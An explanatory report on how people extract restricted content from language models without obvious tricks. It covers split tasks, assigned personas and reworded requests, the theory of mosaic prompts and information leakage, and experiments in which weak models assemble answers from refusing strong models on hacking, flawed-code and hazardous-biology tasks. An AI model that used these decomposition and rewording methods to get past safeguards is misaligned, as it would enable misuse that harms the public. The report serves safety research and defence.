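# Getting restricted content from language models without a jailbreak: split tasks, assigned roles and reworded requests

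## What counts as a jailbreak, and what refusal training teaches

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large amount of text, then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. Pretraining gives the model knowledge that could help someone commit fraud, write malware or build a weapon. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests that the developer classes as harmful. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude have gone through this training, and people have looked for ways around it since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

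Some of those ways are plainly tricks, such as a string of gibberish that a search algorithm found. Others look like ordinary conversation, as when a person asks for a task in small steps, assigns the model a role, or rewords the request. Whether these count as "jailbreaks" depends partly on the definition, which has practical consequences. In June 2026 a commercial model went offline for more than two weeks because of an alleged jailbreak that an outside expert said was not one.

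### How a model comes to refuse

The simplest method is supervised training. The developer pairs harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjusts the model until it tends to produce such replies. Preference training usually follows. The model produces several replies to one prompt, and people or another model pick the best one, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. Training then makes replies of that kind more likely.

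*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version that OpenAI used for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what is allowed. The developers give a model the prompt and the specification, record its reasoning and answer, and discard the examples that a second "judge" model rates as unsafe. They then train on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. In a further stage, the model generates replies and receives a reward for complying or refusing correctly.

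Developers rarely rely on the trained model alone. Many add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, distinguish pre-filters, which screen a request before it reaches the chat model, from post-filters, which check the answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers of both sorts around Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, along with later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and it leads to over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A block by a classifier can look much like a refusal by the model, so a study that relies only on the chat window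 may well be measuring both.

### What the examples leave open

Suppose Ana's friends are planning a surprise party for her and train the household's AI assistant to keep it secret. They train it on direct requests, which state the aim openly, such as "Is there a surprise party for me on Saturday?" The assistant learns to decline. It may have learned to protect the secret, or to react to the words "surprise party". Both rules fit every training example, and they produce different responses only when Ana asks in some other way.

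Real refusal training has the same gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that no developer can include every rewording of every harmful request, so the method depends on the model generalising from a few examples per kind of harm. It often does, and they cite earlier work in which refusal training in one language carried over to others. It carried over badly to the past-tense requests they studied, and they suspect that the refusal examples included too few requests of that form. They infer this from how the models behaved, since outsiders seldom see the training data.

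Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) gives the explanation that most later authors repeat for why safety training fails. Pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so the model has abilities that no refusal example covered. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem as overfitting, in which a model trained on limited safety data learns the patterns particular to that data. Wei and colleagues also identify a separate cause, competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict with refusing.

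Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI also criticize refusal training. They argue that it teaches a model when to refuse but too little about what an unsafe answer contains, so the model decides based on the intent a prompt appears to express. In their example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more sinister-sounding one that asked for the same information. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show the kind of error to expect. Such errors are a particular problem for dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

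Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the request. During training, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A very helpful but clearly unsafe reply (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0) gets a reward of 0. A safe, general answer that omits the dangerous detail (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1) gets 0.6, and a bare refusal gets less because it helps so little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that has also shifted towards judging answers. But the reward is based on one prompt and one final reply, so a series of replies that are each safe would pass even if someone later combined them into something harmful.

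### Three ways of asking

*Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks that each look acceptable and combining the answers outside the model. Suppose Ana asks which evening her sister has reserved the car, whether the back room of her favourite restaurant is free on Saturday, and whether her flatmate has plans that night. No single answer gives the party away, but when Ana combines them, they leave little doubt. In experiments, a second AI model often combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with a weak model that will answer anything but lacks the necessary knowledge, and a strong model that has the knowledge but refuses. The attacker uses the weak model to combine the answers the strong model gives to the subtasks.

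*Persona framing* means giving the model or the user a role or scenario that changes the context of a request. For example, Ana asks the assistant to speak as the caterer going over Saturday's menu, or she says she is the caterer.

*Rewording* means changing the language of a request while keeping what it asks for. For example, Ana asks who is coming to Saturday's "get-together" instead of the "surprise party". For this assistant, "surprise party" is a triggering cue, a word or phrase with an openly harmful or sensitive meaning that tends to set off a refusal.

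The methods overlap in practice, since a new role nearly always brings new wording. If the caterer story or the "get-together" wording works, the assistant itself tells Ana about the party, whereas with decomposition she pieces the secret together from separate answers.

### Two meanings of "without a jailbreak"

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a restricted request *P* by sending a modified request *P′*. Xu and colleagues describe the same idea as a transformation *T* that turns a harmful prompt into a jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's answer fulfils the original harmful prompt. The judge isn't shown the transformed prompt, because it may no longer resemble the original.

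Decomposition is not a jailbreak by that test, because no single reply fulfils the harmful request. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) use "without jailbreaking" in this sense in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, and they formally model this kind of adversary separately. Brown and colleagues also treat decomposition and jailbreaks as different strategies. A jailbreak can still span several messages. Xu and colleagues count multi-round attacks as jailbreaks because these attacks steer a conversation until the model itself produces the disallowed content.

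A looser definition of a jailbreak could still include decomposition. In a post of July 2026, Anthropic described jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". If a safeguard is meant to keep a person from completing a task, splitting that task into innocent questions bypasses it.

With persona framing and rewording, the model does give the prohibited answer, so "without a jailbreak" can only mean here that the prompt contained no special trick. Many authors would reject the phrase. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call a change of verb tense a jailbreak, though they stress how simple it is. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists personas, storytelling and fictional settings among jailbreak strategies, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) includes hypothetical scenarios. The industry consortium MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, puts role-playing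 in the same test suite as encoded text, according to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. This broad usage makes sense because a developer wants to know whether the model gave the prohibited answer, however simple or clever the prompt was.

The narrow usage reserves "jailbreak" for something a person has engineered. This is also reasonable, because ordinary users often rephrase questions, and a sentence that anyone might type by accident is poor evidence of an attack. Calling such a sentence a jailbreak shifts attention from a gap in the safeguards to the user's conduct.

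The Fable 5 dispute was about this difference. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes her account that Fable 5 had refused one wording of a request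 about flawed code and answered another. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying of the answers, "That is not a guardrail bypass." She argued that defenders need exactly this sort of help.

Anthropic's later account is less clear-cut. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls the technique a bypass, acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and announces a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic rated the episode a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin. It had an obvious interest in that rating, though it also reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Both sides were probably partly right, because the safeguard failed to stop a kind of request it was set to stop, but the request was routine work. Whether this was rewording at all is debatable, since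 finding flaws and fixing them overlap but are not quite the same task.

From here on, this report uses "jailbreak" in the broad sense, to mean any prompt written to make a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, even if the language is plain. Persona framing and rewording are jailbreaks only when someone uses them for that purpose, so the same words from a user without that aim don't count. Decomposition is not a jailbreak as long as each answer is acceptable by itself. Whether the prompt was a trick and whether any single answer was prohibited are therefore separate questions.

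### What the numbers measure

The refusal rate is the share of requests or tasks that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks completed, but studies differ considerably in how they judge completion. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply and did not score its accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed many attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt produced an unsafe reply. They used three judges, whose figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 25% to 61%. Xu and colleagues complain that the rate also doesn't show whether an attack works reliably from run to run or works on other models.

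An attack's success rate means little without a baseline, so MLCommons first records how a system responds to a naive user with no hostile aim. It then applies its attacks and reports the drop in safety, which it calls the "Resilience Gap".

For decomposition the usual success rate fails altogether, because it counts explicitly impermissible outputs and there may be none. Glukhov and colleagues instead test how well the attacker can answer the harmful question before and after consulting the safeguarded model. Brown and colleagues do something similar with misuse uplift, which is how much more of a harmful task a person completes with a strong model than with the weaker tools already at hand. In their experiments a weak model stands in for the person, and the calculation is a subtraction:

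uplift = (success rate of the attack on the strong model) − (success rate of the weak model alone)

If the weak model alone completes 30 of 100 tasks and the attack completes 70, the uplift is 40 percentage points. If the weak model alone completes 68, the uplift is 2 points, even though the attack still completes 70.

A low refusal rate does not by itself show that a model enabled harm. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. But most of those questions are only adjacent to misuse and break no provider's policy, so the models had no reason to refuse them. In other studies, the model answers a harmful request, but only with generalities of little use to anyone. Safe-completion training of the kind OpenAI adopted should make such replies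 more common. A reply may also be accurate and detailed but contain information that is easy to find elsewhere. Brown and colleagues report that internet searches and freely downloadable models without safety training are enough to solve most existing safety-test tasks.

Uplift also has a weakness, because it depends on the date. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity automatically gives the lowest rating to a finding that takes an attacker no further than existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A hypothetical jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

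## Theory: why one request at a time is not enough to judge harm

Refusal training and guard models mostly judge one request or one answer at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that such safeguards can't guarantee safety even if they judge every text correctly, because people can combine texts outside the model.

"Censorship" has a technical meaning here. The provider chooses a set *P* of permissible texts. A censorship mechanism lets through any text in *P* and replaces every other text with one from *P*, such as a refusal. Whether a text belongs to *P* can depend on its wording, as with a list of banned slurs, or on its meaning, as with a ban on instructions for crime. Guard models are designed to classify text by meaning.

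### From disguised answers to assembled ones

Judging meaning is difficult even for a single text. For computer programs, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being malware. The theorem doesn't strictly cover real computers, because their memory is finite, but Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. They also prove that an output filter fails completely if the model can write in a code that the user can decode but the filter can't. Any innocent text could then encode a prohibited one, so a consistent filter would have to block everything or nothing.

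In those cases the model still produces a prohibited answer and the filter fails to recognise it. Decomposition requires no such failure. Glukhov and colleagues call it a "mosaic prompt" and write the prohibited text as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a permissible piece and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. When Ana asks about the car, the back room and her flatmate's evening, the answers are the pieces, and *S* is her understanding of how they fit together. A filter can judge every piece correctly and still miss *S*, which exists only in Ana's head. Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction, as Glukhov and colleagues note. Several robots that may not harm humans each do something apparently innocent, and together they poison someone.

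They take the argument to an extreme. Suppose Ana's assistant may reply only "yes" or "no". Three replies are enough to identify one evening of the week, because three yes-or-no answers distinguish eight possibilities. In principle, a person could recover a prohibited text of any length this way, one bit at a time, so an output filter can prevent every leak only by giving the same reply to everything. This worst case requires an input filter that lets intricate instructions through and a model that follows them without error, which Glukhov and colleagues doubted GPT-4 could do in 2023. An ordinary mosaic requires neither, because its questions and answers are usually both innocent.

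They conclude that censorship is a computer security problem, not only a machine learning problem that a better classifier would eventually solve. Security engineers are used to problems they cannot solve, and they limit the damage by controlling access and monitoring users.

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the same paper, concedes that the result based on Rice's theorem concerns edge cases that attackers may never find, so demanding provable safety could be too strict. But Glukhov and colleagues think attackers could use mosaic prompts reliably, especially by spreading the pieces over separate conversations, accounts or models.

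### Two kinds of adversary

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) formalizes these ideas. It treats decomposition as misuse "without jailbreaking" and defines two adversaries by their goals.

A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a prohibited output. For each prompt *q* there is a set *T* of prohibited outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the answer is in *T* and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no prompt lets the adversary score 1. Jailbreaks and the usual attack success rate both fit this definition.

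An *inferential adversary* tries to reach a prohibited conclusion from the model's answers, all of which may be permissible. Its score depends on how far those answers move its beliefs towards that conclusion.

Ana could be either kind of adversary. As a security adversary, she wants the assistant to tell her about the party, and she succeeds even if it gets the date wrong. As an inferential adversary, she wants to know the date and doesn't care whether the assistant mentions a party.

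To score the inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues define *impermissible information leakage*:

leakage = *p*_after × ln(*p*_after / *p*_before)

Here *p*_before is the probability the adversary assigns to the correct, prohibited answer before consulting the model, and *p*_after is the probability afterwards. Suppose Ana is at first 25% confident that the party is on Saturday, and the assistant's answers raise this to 80%. The leakage is 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.25), or about 0.93. The values below use natural logarithms, and another base would rescale them all by the same factor.

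| Belief before | Belief after | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.11 |

The formula multiplies by *p*_after to distinguish the two rows with a ratio of 9. An adversary who goes from 10% to 90% has practically learned the answer, whereas one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% still has almost no idea. The logarithm of the ratio alone, a standard measure called pointwise mutual information, would be the same for both, making them seem equally dangerous. Counting right and wrong answers would be simpler but would miss changes in confidence. In the last row, the adversary was already fairly sure, so the model added little.

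The measure is deliberately one-sided. If the assistant's answers wrongly convince Ana that the party is on Friday, her beliefs have changed a great deal, but she hasn't learned the secret, so the leakage isn't positive. Ordinary mutual information, which averages over all possible answers, would count her false certainty as information gained.

To apply the formula, someone must decide in advance which answers are prohibited and have access to the adversary's beliefs. In experiments, the adversary is another language model answering multiple-choice questions, so researchers can read the probability it gives each option, which they cannot do with a person. The formula also measures knowledge of an answer, which may fall well short of the ability to act on it.

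### What a guarantee would cost

A provider worried about inferential adversaries needs a limit on leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues call this requirement *information censorship*. The provider sets a bound ε, and the safeguard must keep expected leakage at or below ε for every adversary the provider considers and any *k* questions that adversary might ask. The bound applies to average leakage because the safeguard may behave randomly.

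Their example of such a safeguard is *randomised response*, which they adapt from a method for protecting people's privacy in surveys. The mechanism returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The probability is

*t* = min(ε / *L*, 1)

where *L* is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause without the safeguard. If *L* is 2 and the provider will tolerate 0.5, then *t* is 0.25, and three requests in four get an empty reply.

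If Ana's assistant went silent only when she came close to the truth, she could infer the party from its silence. Under randomised response, the chance of an empty reply doesn't depend on what the answer would have been, so Ana learns nothing from getting one.

But she can ask again, and with *t* at 0.25, five attempts at the same question give her about a 76% chance of at least one real answer. Total leakage can therefore exceed the limit set for each question. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage over *k* questions is at most *k* × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. That term disappears under some conditions, such as when the model's replies are deterministic. Even then, a provider who wants to keep the total at 0.5 over five questions can allow only 0.1 for each. In the example, this lowers *t* to 0.05, so the model answers one request in twenty.

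If an empty reply is worth nothing to legitimate users, the model's expected value to them falls to *t* times what it was, which here is 5%.

Randomised response is crude, and a more selective mechanism might do better. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism that meets the bound. Imagine a baker who needs to know which evening to deliver the cake. She wants the same fact as Ana, for an innocent reason. If the assistant can't tell them apart, any reply that leaves Ana no wiser leaves the baker no wiser either. The theorem puts this in general terms. What a legitimate user can learn from a reply is at most ε plus two other quantities:

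- the uncertainty about the user's own question that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the harmful question
- what the reply teaches the adversary about permissible matters

For the baker, the first quantity is zero, because anyone who knows the date of the party knows when to deliver the cake. If Ana also learns nothing about permissible matters from the reply, the baker can learn no more than ε. For someone who asks the assistant to convert grams to ounces, the first quantity is large and the theorem imposes no real constraint.

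Glukhov and colleagues say that such defences "inevitably incur safety-utility trade-offs", and this is right wherever legitimate and harmful knowledge overlap. But the loss of utility falls mainly on people whose work is closest to the danger, such as defenders who study malware. The theorem doesn't show that everyone must lose equally, and it assumes that the safeguard treats the baker and Ana alike. An assistant that could check who was asking could answer the baker in full, which is how the access controls in *LLM Censorship* might ease the trade-off. The provider would then have to verify identities and decide whom to trust, a different problem that isn't obviously easier.

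Information censorship is better seen as a standard for judging safeguards than as a safeguard a company could install. To set *t*, the provider would need to know the worst leakage any question could cause for any adversary, whatever their prior beliefs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that checking all combinations of questions is even harder.

They see a precedent in data privacy. Organisations once tried to anonymise datasets by removing names, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details could identify people. Differential privacy addresses this by adding controlled noise to data or query results, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Differential privacy protects every record in the same way, without anyone having to decide which facts are sensitive, whereas information censorship requires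 someone to first list the harmful questions and their prohibited answers.

### Hard but benign, easy but malicious

The mosaic argument covers only tasks whose pieces are all permissible. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) extend it to tasks where one step is openly harmful. They observe that many harmful tasks combine a hard but benign part with an easy but malicious one. A strong model with thorough refusal training will do the hard part, and a weak, freely downloadable model will do the easy part. Freely downloadable models often have lighter refusal training, and users can remove it with further training. Neither model could complete the task alone, as with the two models used by Brown and colleagues' hypothetical attacker.

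Suppose Ana's brother Ben wants to spoil her surprise party with a witty announcement in verse. The household assistant writes good verse but won't announce the party. An old program on Ben's laptop will write anything, but badly. Ben asks the assistant for a poem about dinner on Saturday, then has the old program change "dinner" to "Ana's surprise party". The assistant wrote nearly all of the announcement without writing anything prohibited.

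In their formal version, the adversary has a set of models and a test that identifies the output it wants. On each turn it looks at everything the models have produced so far and chooses a model and a prompt. It wins if any output passes the test within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this is the familiar misuse of a single system. The definition does not require any safeguard to fail. The strong model's work need not appear in the final product, because a weak model can also learn from the strong model's solutions to related harmless tasks. In most of their experiments, pairs of models succeeded far more often than either model alone.

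Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model, meaning roughly one that refuses malicious requests, can enable harm without ever producing a malicious output. A stricter definition of alignment might also require the model to consider what its work is for. There is some case for this when a subtask has few innocent uses, but Ben's request gives the assistant no reason for suspicion. An assistant that questioned everyone who wanted a poem about dinner would be useless to almost all of them.

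Developers usually test a model by itself before release, but if a better weak model comes out later, an attacker can combine the two, and the earlier result may no longer hold even though the tested model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use. They don't say that developers should withhold every ability that could contribute to harm. A model that was only good at explaining information, such as server logs, might help an attacker prepare material for a weaker model, but it would also help engineers find and fix bugs.

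### What the theory takes for granted

This shows what is possible, but how often it matters in practice depends on whether harmful tasks divide into suitable parts, whether people can combine the answers, and whether the model supplies anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Some tasks can't be split into innocent questions. If Ana wants to know the name of the magician her friends have hired, she can't deduce it from the answers to other questions, so she has to ask for it. Glukhov and colleagues found the same problem among their failures. For some purely factual questions, the attacking model's "subquestion" was the original question, and they suspect there was no good way to split it. More often, the subquestions left out context that the other model needed, so it replied that it couldn't answer. A subquestion must contain enough context to be answerable but not so much that it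 reveals the purpose. The attacking models were small, however, and Glukhov and colleagues expect better ones to ask better questions.

The person must also know how the pieces fit. *LLM Censorship* illustrates this with the alphabet. Any model will supply letters, and letters can spell out any prohibited text, but only someone who already has the text knows which letters to ask for. Many cases fall between that extreme and Ana's three questions, and Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs assessing case by case. Someone who can plan the subtasks, spot a wrong answer and assemble the rest may already have much of the relevant expertise.

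Jones and colleagues' definition of misuse is only interesting if the adversary's abilities are limited, because a person who could complete the whole task alone could "misuse" any model by having it copy out the result. They think such limits are realistic when the work exceeds human ability, or when it is automated, meaning that a person fixes a strategy in advance and lets software run it many times. Automation seems more relevant to current misuse, and it reduces the expertise a person needs, because a weak model can do some of the planning and assembly.

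The hardest assumption to check is that the parts weren't freely available already. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* measures leakage against what the attacking model believes on its own, without internet search. Suppose Ana could have raised her confidence from 25% to 70% by looking at the restaurant's public booking page. The assistant's answers, which bring her to 80%, leak 0.93 measured against her original belief but only 0.11 measured against what she could have found anyway, so most of the apparent danger comes from the choice of baseline. This is a serious concern because Brown and colleagues found that searches and unrestricted models are enough for most existing safety-test tasks. The model's answers can still add risk, though, because a search takes time and skill, and people don't always find the answers they could.

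Better free models raise the baseline, so a strong model adds less to what people can do without it. They are also better at planning subtasks and combining answers, so people can get more out of the strong model. Jones and colleagues expect misuse of model combinations to grow as both weak and strong models improve, and in their experiments, success rates generally rose with the quality of each. But a higher success rate for the pair need not mean more misuse uplift, because the baseline may have risen too.

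## Experiments on splitting a task into harmless-looking steps

In 2024 Jones and colleagues tested whether two models together could do what neither could do alone. They chose four kinds of task: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and the weak ones were freely downloadable models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A person split up the flawed-code and image tasks, and the weak model split up the hacking-script and tweet tasks.

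The largest gain came from combining Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, which together produced working code with the intended flaw in 43% of 300 cases. Llama 2 alone succeeded in only 2% because it lacked the skill, and Opus alone never succeeded because it nearly always refused. When Jones and colleagues had each model do every part of the split task by itself, neither got above about 3%, so splitting achieved little here without combining two models that fail for different reasons.

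The jump to 43% was the largest gain among fifteen pairings. Mistral 7B alone succeeded in 24% of cases, and adding Opus raised that to 50%. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31% with Opus, and adding the smallest Claude 3 model didn't help it. On 130 hacking scripts, the best pair reached 22%, against 11% for the better of the two models alone. On three sets of 100 image prompts, the pair succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases, while neither model alone exceeded 12% on any set.

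Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which model had made each one. They used GPT-4 to judge the code and the scripts, and admit that some of them struggled to tell without a model's help whether code was correct. The tweet experiment provides even weaker evidence, because GPT-4 also simulated the tweets' readers.

Brown and colleagues later pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues had published. Those tasks can't show whether splitting helps against a model that will do them on request. The original result still stands for the Claude 3 models in the experiment, which refused nearly everything.

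In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues compared decomposition with a jailbreak. They took 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A guard model had flagged all of them as unsafe, and it also screened the inputs and outputs of the target model, Llama 3.1 70B. For each question, a small attacking model either asked the target subquestions or used PAIR, an established automated jailbreak. The two models typically exchanged six messages per question.

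They scored both methods by leakage, which measures how much the attacker's confidence in the right answer rises. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on biology and PAIR leaked 0.43. If leakage is calculated with natural logarithms, a score of 0.95 means that an attacker starting at 25% confidence ends at about 81%, and a score of 0.43 means that it ends at about 55%. On chemistry, the same attacker scored 0.48 with decomposition and 0.32 with PAIR, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, both methods leaked less, but decomposition leaked significantly more than PAIR in both subjects.

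Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because it had to get a prohibited question past the filter and obtain a clear answer in a single exchange, while each subquestion could contribute part of the answer. But they chose questions that the guard model flagged, whether or not the target model would refuse them. Brown and colleagues found that strong models answer most WMDP questions directly, so this experiment mainly tested a way around a filter and is weaker evidence about refusal training.

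### Questions that are both hard and refused

Brown and colleagues set out to build a test without these weaknesses. They needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong, because only such questions can show misuse uplift. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful and more difficult ones, and it did so in large numbers without objecting. A rewritten question then had to pass three filters:

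- three strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which served as the safety-trained models, refused it
- the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five runs

Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second, and 50 biology questions remained after the last. The paper's appendix gives a different total, 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but either way about 1% or less of the candidates remained. Brown and colleagues also tried difficult mathematics questions and the standard requests from jailbreak benchmarks, and found none that were both hard enough and consistently refused. Questions with both properties seem to be rare outside dual-use science and security.

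The 50 questions appear to measure knowledge of biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on other hard biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions. The answer key is less reliable because it is based on agreement between three models, not a biologist's judgement.

Brown and colleagues then tried four jailbreaks and two versions of decomposition on seven target models. Each attack could call the target up to twelve times per question. In both versions of decomposition, Qwen2.5-7B planned the subquestions and wrote the final answer. In the second, the copy that planned the subquestions had extra training for that task. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

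| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

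GPT-5 stood out for resisting all four jailbreaks fairly well but decomposition much less well, as the theory predicts for a model whose developer has worked hard to prevent jailbreaks. Decomposition with the trained planner also did best against o3 and, by a small margin, against GPT-4o. Against the other four models, the best jailbreak did as well or better. In Brown and colleagues' own figures, one jailbreak did slightly better than their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they claim the best result for their method.

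At the bottom of the table, the attacks hardly matter. The model o3-mini answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7%. These questions had passed the filter for refusals, but only Claude models had done the refusing. For someone with access to o3-mini, neither a trick nor a split was necessary. (The figure for o3 is puzzling. Brown and colleagues write that it refused over 90% of the questions, which is hard to square with 31.3% correct.)

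With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. Brown and colleagues report margins of only 2 or 3 points, probably because these reflect repeated runs on the same questions. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the individual scores because every attack faced the same 50 questions, but a difference like 67.3 against 65.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is effectively a tie. Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions by the same method. Decomposition helped less on these, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

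### Correct answers, guesses and uplift

GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly because refusals count as wrong answers. An attacker could have scored about 25% without GPT-5 by guessing among the four options for each question, so the rise from 1.3% to between 45% and 51% greatly overstates what the attacker gained.

Uplift has to be measured from what the weak model can do alone. Brown and colleagues say only that Qwen2.5-7B scored close to chance on these questions. When it both planned and answered the subquestions, without a strong model, it scored between 28% and 33%. GPT-5 added between 12 and 26 percentage points over these baselines, which is still a real contribution from a model that refused almost every question when asked openly.

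The comparison with jailbreaks also favours decomposition, because the weak model writes the final answer and can guess when the target's answers don't help, while a refused jailbreak apparently scores zero. An attacker who guessed every time GPT-5 refused could have raised the best jailbreak's score from 18.7% to as much as 39%. Decomposition would still lead on GPT-5, but by much less, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the jailbreak would probably score clearly higher.

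Splitting a question might improve answers even when no model refuses, because it gives the models more text to work with and more chances to reason. As a control for this, Brown and colleagues split ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers anyway, and compared the results with asking it directly. Splitting lowered accuracy on these questions, whereas accuracy on the harmful set rose with the number of subquestions. This makes sense if splitting loses information and so helps only when the model would refuse the direct question.

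At least two of the targets also refused more often than their final scores suggest. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subquestions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, even though the attacker had written them to look harmless. Attacks did better where the target answered more subquestions. Splitting a task can also be combined with jailbreaking. On an easier set of 126 questions, jailbreaking the subquestions that the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused raised the score from 84% to 87%.

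Uplift shrinks when the attacker starts with a better model. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with four stronger open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Help from GPT-5 raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 68% to 78% but left Qwen3-235B's at 73%. A Qwen3 model had helped to set the answer key, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complied more often than GPT-5, added 20 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and 12 to Qwen3-235B's. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B gained much more from both targets, but they had refused some of the questions when asked directly, which lowered their starting scores. An attacker could remove those refusals with a little more training.

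A person running Qwen2.5-72B alone would have outscored one who combined Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5. Brown and colleagues spent less time tuning these later attacks and expect better results are possible. They also argue that a safeguarded model can still help someone who already has an equally good model, because the provider's hardware may be much faster or its model may come with better tools. A multiple-choice test can't measure either advantage.

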